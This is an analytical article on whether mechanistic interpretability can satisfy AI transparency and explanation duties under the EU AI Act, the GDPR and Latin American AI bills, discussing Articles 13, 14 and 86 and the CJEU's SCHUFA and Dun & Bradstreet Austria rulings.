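# Can mechanistic interpretability satisfy the transparency duties in the EU AI Act and the Brazilian, Chilean and Argentine AI bills?

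## Background: four kinds of transparency duty and two meanings of explanation

Transparency duties in AI law are obligations to tell people that an AI system is in use, how to interpret its output, why it led to a particular decision, or how its developers built and tested it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, imposes such duties, and bills in Brazil, Chile and Argentina would create similar ones. Mechanistic interpretability is a field of research that explains the behaviour of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, by identifying the computations inside them. Lawmakers and interpretability researchers may mean different things by the word "explain".

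Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant after software has ranked the applications, and a statute obliges the employer to explain the decision. A laboratory examines the software and shows that a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, pushed the application down the list. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a paper that calls for shared guidelines for checking such research, observes that regulations require a transparent outcome but leave the method open. So the laws neither exclude nor endorse the circuit as an answer. Whether it meets the employer's duty depends largely on who has the right to the explanation and what that person needs it for.

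### Who owes what to whom

The AI Act assigns duties by role. Article 3 defines a provider, roughly, as whoever develops an AI system (or has one developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. Brazil's bill calls the two *desenvolvedor* and *aplicador*. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicant is the affected person, meaning the person someone makes a decision about with the help of AI. The Act also uses the term "affected person", but Article 3 doesn't define it.

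The Act uses "transparency" for several tasks. Recital 27, in the Act's non-binding preamble, lists traceability, explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limits, and informing affected persons of their rights (quoted in the online commentary *Transparency Obligations*). These tasks have different audiences, and a document that does one well may be useless for another. This section sorts them into four duties.

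The notice duty is the simplest because it doesn't require anyone to describe how the system works. Under Article 50, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider of an electricity company's chatbot must design it so that customers learn that a machine is answering, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Deployers who publish deep fakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

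The interpretation duty is owed to a business. If the ranking software gives an applicant 62 out of 100, the employer needs to know whether that is a probability or a place in a queue, and how far off it can be for people with foreign diplomas. High-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, are subject to the Act's stricter duties. Article 13 requires their providers to make them transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must give the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical capacity to supply information relevant to explaining its output.

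The applicant then writes to the employer to ask why, a request that falls under the explanation duty. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only under certain conditions, including that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, says the explanation must let people challenge the decision.

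The documentation duty is owed to authorities and to other firms. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a technical file before the system goes on sale, so that public authorities and the independent bodies that certify products can judge whether it complies. Article 53 sets a related duty for makers of general-purpose models, the large models that can handle many different tasks. For example, if a start-up is building a homework tutor on a company's language model, the company must give the start-up a usable account of what the model can and cannot do. Regulators can ask the company for a more detailed file.

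Because of this division, the applicant's claim lies against the employer, who probably lacks the access and expertise to examine the software's internals. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) says the split between provider and deployer reflects real differences in access, expertise and control, and notes that dividing the obligations also divides the questions people can ask and the information available to answer them. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, concludes that a deployer cannot adequately explain a decision if the provider's system was not transparent enough for the deployer to interpret. This matters for interpretability research because a mechanistic finding, meaning a statement about a model's internal parts offered as an account of its behaviour, normally requires access to those parts. The provider has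 that access, or sometimes only the firm that licensed the model to the provider, so the applicant may be two or three contracts away from anyone who could produce such a finding.

### Statutes, regulators and the duty to give reasons

Brazil, Chile, Argentina and most EU member states have civil-law systems, in which lawyers start from a written code or statute rather than from earlier court rulings. Two features of these systems are relevant here.

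A statute can state a general rule and leave others to supply the detail, as the AI Act does. Article 11 refers to an annex for the minimum contents of the technical file, and the Commission may amend that annex as technology develops. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) expect providers of high-risk systems to rely heavily on technical standards that the European standards bodies are still writing. Once the EU has published the references to those standards, the law presumes that a provider's system conforms if the provider follows them.

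*Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) reports that Peru's 2023 AI law was a short declaration of principles without concrete obligations, and that it took practical shape only with a government regulation in September 2025. A Peruvian law lecturer cited in the paper expects private firms to argue that the regulation goes further than the statute allows. Similarly, whether "explain" ever comes to include features and circuits may depend on a standard or decree that does not exist yet. A regulator who demanded them could also face the objection that the statute does not require them.

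The four texts also differ in legal force. The AI Act is an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Its latest amendment is a law of July 2026, listed in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Latin American texts are bills, so they are not binding and their wording can still change. Chile's bill has poor political prospects, according to Gutiérrez and Hurtado.

The other habit is much older than AI. Public bodies in these systems must state reasons for their acts, a duty called *motivação* in Brazil, *motivación* or *fundamentación* in Spanish, and *Begründung* in German. Brazil's federal law on administrative procedure, Law 9.784 of 1999, requires authorities to indicate the facts and legal grounds of their decisions. Chile's Law 19.880, in the copy published by the tax authority SII, similarly requires that acts affecting an individual's rights always state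 their facts and legal grounds. *Motivación del acto administrativo jurisprudencia reciente de la Corte Suprema*, a commentary from the Chilean law faculty Derecho UC, reports that the country's Supreme Court treats the statement of reasons as an essential element that must always be present in the act.

A tax office that refuses a refund therefore has to tell the taxpayer which receipts it rejected and under which provision. It does not have to describe the official's thought process. These older rules bind only public bodies, whereas the AI Act's explanation duty covers both public and private deployers. But lawyers used to *motivação* or *Begründung* will probably understand "explain this decision" as a request for facts and grounds, while an engineer is likely to understand it differently.

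### What a neural network is, and why its weights tell a reader so little

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of small units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. The input, such as a text, a picture or an applicant's file, enters as a row of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which may be a score, a label or the next word of a sentence.

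An automatic training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. The network processes an enormous number of examples, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in whatever direction would have made the errors smaller. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

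Anyone who has the model's file can print every weight, but it is hard to work out those mechanisms from the weights. A large model has many billions of weights, none is labelled, and what each one contributes depends on the rest.

Researchers first hoped that single neurons would be easier to read, with one neuron for dogs and another for wheels. That mostly failed because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Even on simple tasks, a network can use a method that no person would guess. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. The network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

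Interpretability researchers study parts of a model that are larger than a single weight but smaller than the whole. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity that stands for something recognisable, such as a place or a tone of voice, and it may be spread across many neurons. Circuits connect such parts. In ranking software, for example, a hypothetical circuit might run from a feature for "gap in employment" to a lower score. Sharkey and colleagues propose a practical test of whether someone understands a mechanism, which is whether the knowledge lets them predict the network's behaviour (including on new inputs), control it, or improve the network's design.

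They also sort the field by the questions that drive it. One line of work concerns why a model made a particular decision. It usually produces input-level explanations, which account for the output in terms of the input data without examining the model's internals. Mechanistic interpretability grew out of a broader question, how a model solves a whole class of problems. This is already a mismatch with the law, because the rejected applicant is asking about one decision. A general mechanism can help explain a single decision, but someone must first show that it was at work in that case.

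### Cause and justifying reason

An employer who rejects a job applicant because a system gave her a low score can honestly explain the decision in two ways. One is to give the cause, meaning whatever in the system produced the score. The other is to give a reason that justifies the rejection, such as that the job requires a licence she does not have.

Legal scholarship distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) takes explaining to mean identifying the main factors that led to a decision, and justifying to mean also showing why the decision is right and just. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) acknowledges that people who ask for an explanation generally want reasons or justifications, but defines explanation as a description of the decision process that a human can follow. The workbook *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021),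 which uses a recruitment tool as its case, treats explanation as justification. Its primary aim is to justify a particular result to the individual whose interests are at stake. Because usage is so unsettled, a provider and a judge could interpret the same statute differently.

The cause of a model's output can differ from the reasons that would justify it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The label "fish" was correct, but anyone asked to justify it would point to fins and gills, which may have played little part in producing it. Similarly, hiring software could rank an applicant low because she used a turn of phrase that was rare among past recruits. The employer could justify the refusal by truthfully saying that she lacks two years of required experience, without disclosing the effect of the phrase. A correct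 account of the circuit would reveal that effect, but it would not justify the refusal.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), which discusses credit scoring, argues firmly that a legal explanation should be a justification rather than a causal account. Nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired during deliberation, Górski points out, yet technical explanations of AI often offer something similar. In Górski's view, a consumer should instead get the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. Górski also cites the American case of *Loomis*, in which the courts tolerated a secret program for predicting reoffending, without any causal account, because there was a separate rationale for the decision.

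Górski's comparison with judges is a good one, but it doesn't fully support his argument. A judge who writes an opinion has at least weighed the reasons in it, whereas an employee who drafts a refusal letter after software has done the ranking may not know what the software responded to, and can find respectable grounds for almost any result. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that people with power over others should make the right decision for the right reasons, because a decision that is justified only by accident doesn't protect anyone from a bad one next time. On that view, the cause of a decision matters even to someone who wants a justification, since it is the only way to check whether the stated reason influenced the decision. Researchers call this quality faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the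 output.

This suggests a more modest use for a mechanistic finding than the one in the hiring example. It could serve as evidence, for an employer, an expert or a court, that the letter explaining the decision to the applicant is true, but it would make a poor letter itself. Hospes and colleagues read the "main elements" in Article 86 as, first of all, the factors behind a decision, in accessible and not too technical form. They expect system developers to need precise technical detail, which affected persons mostly do not need.

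## What the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to disclose

The AI Act does not define "explain" or "interpret", so what a firm has to disclose depends on the wording of each article and on whether that article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems but did not change the text of Articles 13, 14 or 86.

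| Provision | Duty | Who owes it to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Notice | Providers and deployers, to the public | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 | Interpretation | Provider, to the deployer | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14 | Interpretation | Provider, to the deployer's supervising staff | Same dates as Article 13 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Documentation | Provider, to authorities and certifying bodies | Same dates as Article 13 |
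| Article 53 and Annex XI | Documentation | Maker of a general-purpose model, to authorities and firms that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55 | Documentation, together with testing | Maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 | Explanation | Deployer, to the affected person | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |

These dates follow the amended timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page. Annex III lists uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Annex I lists EU product laws, through which the Act covers AI inside medical devices and lifts. According to the recitals to the new regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the delay occurred because technical standards were late and some member states had not set up their supervisory authorities in time.

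Some systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer than the table suggests. Article 111(2) exempts a system that is already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, if one unit is sold before then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company that sells hiring software to a single employer in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it, unchanged, without ever writing the instructions that Article 13 requires. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

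### Notice: Article 50

Besides the rules on chatbots and deep fakes, Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that other software can detect that it is AI-generated. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Providers and deployers must inform people clearly, and no later than their first contact with the system or the content.

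Article 50 requires deployers of systems that infer emotions, or sort people by biometric traits, to inform those exposed "of the operation of the system". This probably means telling people that the system is running, since the rest of the article concerns awareness, although the phrase alone could be read as a duty to explain how the system works. On the more likely reading, a shop could comply by putting a clear sign at the door.

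The European Commission's guidance on Article 50, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before the article began to apply. There is also a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm guide, explains that the Act is binding, the guidelines are a non-binding interpretation, and the code is voluntary. Signing the code gives firms a structured way to demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it may adopt binding common rules instead.

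### Interpretation: Articles 13 and 14

Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. It doesn't mention feature attribution, counterfactuals, circuits or any other technique, and it doesn't define the "appropriate type and degree" of transparency.

The table below lists the phrases in Article 13 and in Annex IV, which covers the technical file, about explaining or interpreting a system's output or describing its logic and design. The wording comes from the European Commission's consolidated text and its *Annex IV* page. The 2026 regulation did not change Annex IV.

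| Place | Wording | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Deployer |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | "where applicable", capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" | Deployer |
| Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | "where applicable", "information to enable deployers to interpret the output" | Deployer |
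| Article 13(3)(d) | "technical measures put in place to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" | Deployer |
| Article 13(3)(f) | "where relevant", mechanisms to "collect, store and interpret the logs" | Deployer |
| Annex IV, 2(b) | "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" | Authority |
| Annex IV, 2(b) | "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" | Authority |
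| Annex IV, 2(b) | "the main classification choices" and "the relevance of the different parameters" | Authority |
| Annex IV, 2(c) | architecture, "explaining how software components build on or feed into each other" | Authority |
| Annex IV, 2(e) | an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs | Authority |
| Annex IV, 3 | the technical measures actually in place for that purpose | Authority |

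Article 13 mentions explaining output only once, in the list of what the instructions for use must contain, and the phrase begins with "where applicable". Read literally, it requires a provider to describe whatever explanatory capability the system has, but not to build one. For example, if hiring software can show which parts of an application lowered a score, the provider must say so in the instructions. A provider whose software lacks this function may have nothing to report under that item, and any pressure to add it has to come from the general standard in the article's first paragraph.

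On one reading, a provider can meet that standard without explaining how the system works internally. A doctor can interpret a blood test without knowing the chemistry behind it if the laboratory states the normal range and the margin of error. Similarly, the provider of the hiring software has done enough once the employer knows what a score of 62 means, how often such scores are wrong, and for which groups they are less reliable. The required contents of the instructions fit this reading, since most of them concern purpose, accuracy, risks, input data and performance for particular groups.

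Recital 72, which covers the instructions for use and the interpretation of outputs, supports a stricter view (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). It states that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works, as well as its strengths and limits. Understanding how a system works requires more than understanding what its output means. But recitals aren't binding, and a court would probably use this one to interpret the article rather than to add a requirement. Even on the stricter view, the provider would be explaining the system to a business customer, who has little use for a description of individual neurons.

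The link between the provider's duty to inform the employer and the employer's duty to explain its decision to the rejected applicant is weaker than one would expect. The second sentence of Article 13(1) ties the appropriate degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter, which include using the system according to its instructions and assigning people to oversee it. The duty to explain a decision to an affected person is in Article 86, in a different chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it owes the employer only enough information to run the software properly. The employer would then have to answer the applicant with whatever the instructions happen to provide. A court might well reject the argument, because the instructions must cover information relevant to explaining the system's output, and it is hard to see who else would need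 that.

Article 14 concerns the people who supervise a high-risk system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets these people understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

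That clause comes closer to mentioning interpretability methods than anything in Article 13. But the tools are only an example of what supervisors may take into account, so a provider can comply without them, and the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". "Available" could mean available on the market, in the research literature, or to this particular deployer. The duty would grow as research improves under the broadest of these meanings, but would cover only the tools the provider chose to supply under the narrowest.

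### Documentation: Articles 11, 53 and 55

The technical file under Annex IV must contain more detail than the instructions for use. But the annex's main phrases, "general logic" and "key design choices", appear under the heading of design specifications and concern decisions that people made. For the hiring software, a provider could report that it chose a neural network, trained it on ten years of past applications, set it to predict who would pass probation, and assumed that past recruits were a fair sample. This information would help an inspector, but the provider could write it without knowing what the network learned from the data.

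The phrase "the relevance of the different parameters" is harder to interpret. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the weights, and nobody can state the relevance of billions of weights one by one. The phrase may instead refer to the variables that a system takes into account, such as years of experience. The same wording appears in the annex for general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*), which also requires the "number of parameters", where the word clearly means weights. If the word has one meaning throughout that annex, model makers would have to describe what different weights, or groups of them, contribute. The annex qualifies this requirement with "as applicable", and hardly any provider could fully meet it if a regulator insisted on the technical meaning.

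Under Article 11, small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and certifying bodies must accept. Many companies that sell specialised recruitment or credit software are probably small enough to qualify, so the files on some of the systems that matter most to individuals could lack detail. For AI inside products under Annex I, the Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people equally well. It may then limit several of the Act's requirements for those products, including Articles 11, 13 and 14.

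General-purpose models follow their own timetable. The duty to document them has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Models already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not impose penalties before 2 August 2026, according to Stieffatre's news report *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. A company that builds a model into its own product generally counts as having placed the model on the market, and so has the duty even if it never sells the model separately.

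Annex XI requires every maker of a general-purpose AI model to record its architecture, training methods, data, computing power and energy use, as well as the key design choices and the reasons for them. For models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones with the widest reach, the maker must add a section on how it evaluated the model, including any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Neither section mentions explaining an output. Under Annex XII, the maker gives a separate set of information to firms that build on the model.

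Article 55 mainly requires testing and risk reduction, but this work produces records that the authorities can use. The text, as given on RGPD's *Article 55* page, requires evaluation with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", documented adversarial testing, and the tracking and reporting of serious incidents. Because the state of the art changes, an evaluation method that only a few laboratories use today might later become expected without an amendment to the Act.

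The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, has the most direct power to demand an explanation. Under the new Article 75a, it may order firms to give "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". Its inspectors may question staff, copy records and bring in independent experts, and a firm that supplies misleading information risks a fine. The power covers systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model would usually qualify. National authorities would still supervise hiring software from a start-up that licensed another company's model.

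The 2026 regulation also rewrote the rules on sharing information between firms. If a supplier's model or component goes into a high-risk system, the supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and "technical access" that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to giving providers a legal route to access models they did not build. The two firms negotiate how deep the access goes, by reference to the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

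### Standards and codes

Vague wording such as "sufficiently transparent" would matter less if a technical standard defined it, but the standards are late. Under Recital 40 of the 2026 regulation, the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time". The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13, but the regulation sets no deadline for them. Guidance on how the Act fits together with product law is due by 1 August 2027.

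If a provider has no harmonised standard to follow, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet each requirement. For Article 13, that means stating how deployers should interpret the output and why the chosen measures are adequate. A provider that wanted to rely on an unusual explanation method could justify it in this description, though an authority could disagree.

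The European Commission (2025) published the transparency chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. It covers the documentation duties in Article 53, the first section of Annex XI, and Annex XII. According to the chapter, signatories may need to take market and technological developments into account so that the information stays useful to authorities and to the firms building on their models. Providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. But the recitals to the 2026 regulation state that such codes have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, create no presumption that a signatory complies.

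### Article 86, element by element

The conditions in Article 86 are cumulative, so an applicant who fails one of them has no claim under the article.

The article applies only to a decision "taken by the deployer" on the basis of an AI system's output. It does not require full automation, so a recruiter who reads a ranked list and then rejects the bottom half has probably taken such a decision. Recital 171 is narrower and covers decisions based mainly on the output. If courts follow the recital, an employer could argue that the ranking was one consideration among many.

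Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. It excludes point 2 of the list, on critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A patient whose treatment depends on the AI in a medical device would therefore have no right under Article 86 unless the system also appeared in Annex III. A provider may also conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must document that assessment, and it can't use this exemption for a system that profiles people, as most software for ranking applicants does.

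The decision must also produce legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusal of a loan or a job would normally meet this test, but the order of advertisements on a web page would not. Whether there is an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights depends partly on the person's own view, because the article refers to an impact that "they consider" adverse. An applicant therefore doesn't have to prove discrimination before asking for the information that might reveal it.

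If these conditions are met, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the system's role could mean saying whether the software rejected people automatically or only sorted them for a recruiter. The decision to be explained is the employer's, and the software's score may be only part of it. The article sets no deadline, format or method, and does not mention the model's internal logic. Its second paragraph also allows exceptions and restrictions under EU or national law.

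### Whether Article 86 has any effect yet

Going by the Act's timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm note Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* states the general rule that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives August 2026 for Article 86, although it has changed the date for Article 13 to 2027 and 2028.

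Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes systems on the Annex III list "high-risk", has been postponed until 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer can argue that no system has that legal status, so the right under Article 86 doesn't yet apply. The applicant could reply that Article 86 uses the list only to identify systems, and that the list already exists. Legislators also didn't include Article 86 in the amendment, as they could have if they wanted to postpone her right.

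Article 111(2), the exemption for older systems, counts against the applicant's reply. It limits the whole Act, apart from the prohibited practices, and protects "operators", a term that includes deployers. It covers systems on the market before December 2027, which include every hiring tool in use in December 2026. So even if the tool already counts as high-risk, the exemption seems to release the employer for now. The applicant's best remaining argument is that the recitals describe this grace period as time for providers to adapt their products, which has little to do with an individual's right to an explanation.

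The 2026 regulation does not resolve the conflict. Article 86 has probably had little or no practical effect since August, and an employer who refused a request today would have a reasonable defence. The same exemption could weaken the right after December 2027 too, if the employer is still using an older tool whose design hasn't changed significantly. The Article 26 rule requiring deployers to tell people that an Annex III system is being used on them has also been postponed, and an applicant who doesn't know about the software is unlikely to ask what it did.

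### How much the right adds

If an employer replies to an applicant that software scored all the applications and hers fell below the cut-off, the reply describes the system's role and, arguably, the main element of the decision. But it gives her nothing to contest, so it would fail BEUC's test that an explanation must let people challenge the decision.

BEUC's reading is better supported, at least as a minimum. The article doesn't mention challenges, but under Recital 171 the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and "meaningful" would add little to "clear" if a score alone were enough. BEUC's reading doesn't settle how much detail a challenge requires. An applicant might need only the criteria and the facts that counted against her, or she might also need evidence that the software used those criteria.

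Some legal scholars expect Article 86 to add little to data protection law, even if courts read it generously. Paragraph 3 supports their view, because it applies the article only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, so Article 86 does not apply where that right covers the case.

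Article 86 therefore matters mostly where a person makes the decision but relies on the software. The GDPR's right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 86 has no such limit. If a recruiter looks through the ranked list before rejecting anyone, the decision may fall outside the GDPR's right but within Article 86. The phrase "to the extent" also suggests that the two rights can apply side by side, with Article 86 covering what the GDPR doesn't, such as the software's role in a longer procedure. The more broadly courts read "solely", the fewer decisions will fall under Article 86 alone.

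## What European courts accept as an explanation of an automated decision

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions includes a right to an explanation, and described what the explanation must contain. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gave such a right. The CJEU's interpretations of EU law bind national courts, and its reasoning here is the obvious starting point for interpreting the newer right in Article 86 of the AI Act.

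### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests "solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The GDPR calls the organisation the controller because it decides why and how to use the personal data. A bank that scores its customers with AI is usually the controller under the GDPR and the deployer under the AI Act.

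The GDPR's binding rule on explanations is in Article 15, which lets people ask a controller what data it holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), the controller must disclose whether it makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. If it does, it must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the consequences for the person. Article 22 itself doesn't mention explanations. Recital 71 does, but it isn't binding.

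The phrase "the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which set out what controllers must tell people about the collection of their data. A bank, for example, usually collects the data before it has decided anything. One could therefore argue that the phrase means a general description of the system, identical for every customer, rather than an account of why the bank refused one of them.

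### When a score is itself a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, rejected credit agencies' argument that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to them because they only calculated scores and banks made the decisions. Before the ruling, that argument was a good one, and banks could say that an employee had looked at the score and that only the agency knew how it was calculated. The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

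The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when starting, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, points out that the judgment did not determine how much the person may learn about the logic behind the score.

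The phrase "draws strongly" leaves room for argument when people sometimes overrule the software. If a recruiter rejects everyone below the cut-off apart from two or three applicants a year, a rejected applicant could plausibly argue that the score decided her case. But SCHUFA concerned an agency that supplies scores to other businesses. A company that merely runs ranking software on an employer's instructions may not be a controller, and the applicant would then have to send her GDPR request to the employer.

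### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading case on the content of an explanation is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The agency had sent CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had forecast her behaviour.

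The ruling became final, but the agency sent CK nothing more. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but refused, because it considered that the agency had already told her enough. She went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to specify what the agency must hand over and appointed an expert to advise it.

The expert's minimum list contained the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

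The information that the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. This discrepancy was a good reason to want a check, because "equal weighting" probably did not describe the calculation that led to her being refused the contract.

The Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. Several concerned what "meaningful" requires: whether the controller must disclose the inputs, the parameters and their influence on the score; whether the information must enable the person to contest the decision; and whether she must be able to tell that the decision was really based on what the controller told her. The others concerned trade secrets and data about other people.

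### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU started by comparing translations. Article 15 refers to "useful" information in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, "relevant" information in the Romanian, and "important" information in the Spanish and Polish. The English "meaningful" and the German *aussagekräftig* can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these senses as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court built its definition from those two words.

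The Court reasoned that people need this information mainly so that they can express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains a "genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. A general description given to every customer is therefore not enough.

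The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court did not prohibit formulas, so a controller could still attach one to a plain-language explanation. The Court also cited older guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which advise controllers to find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it.

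According to the judgment, the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the controller used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but it would be difficult to describe a procedure without saying how it used the data. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the result of the actual assessment, including why that result differed from the one it had reported to CK.

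The Court also stated that complex operations do not release the controller from the duty to explain. This could matter a great deal for neural networks, which the judgment does not discuss. Judging by the expert's list, CK's score came from a formula with a limited number of factors, each with its own values and intervals. A bank that uses a neural network may find it much harder to say which principles the network applied, but that difficulty does not excuse it from explaining the decision.

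The judgment partly fits both sides of the debate about causes and justifying reasons. "Actually applied" and "the reasons which led to that decision" both refer to the cause of a decision, so a reasonable justification that played no part in the score would not be enough. The Court did not require the agency to show that refusing CK was right. But it wanted the cause described using data and criteria that CK could recognise and dispute, which is closer to how an official gives reasons than to how an engineer describes a machine.

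### Showing how different data would have changed the result

The CJEU said that for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the result. For instance, the agency might tell CK that the same application would have passed with a different address.

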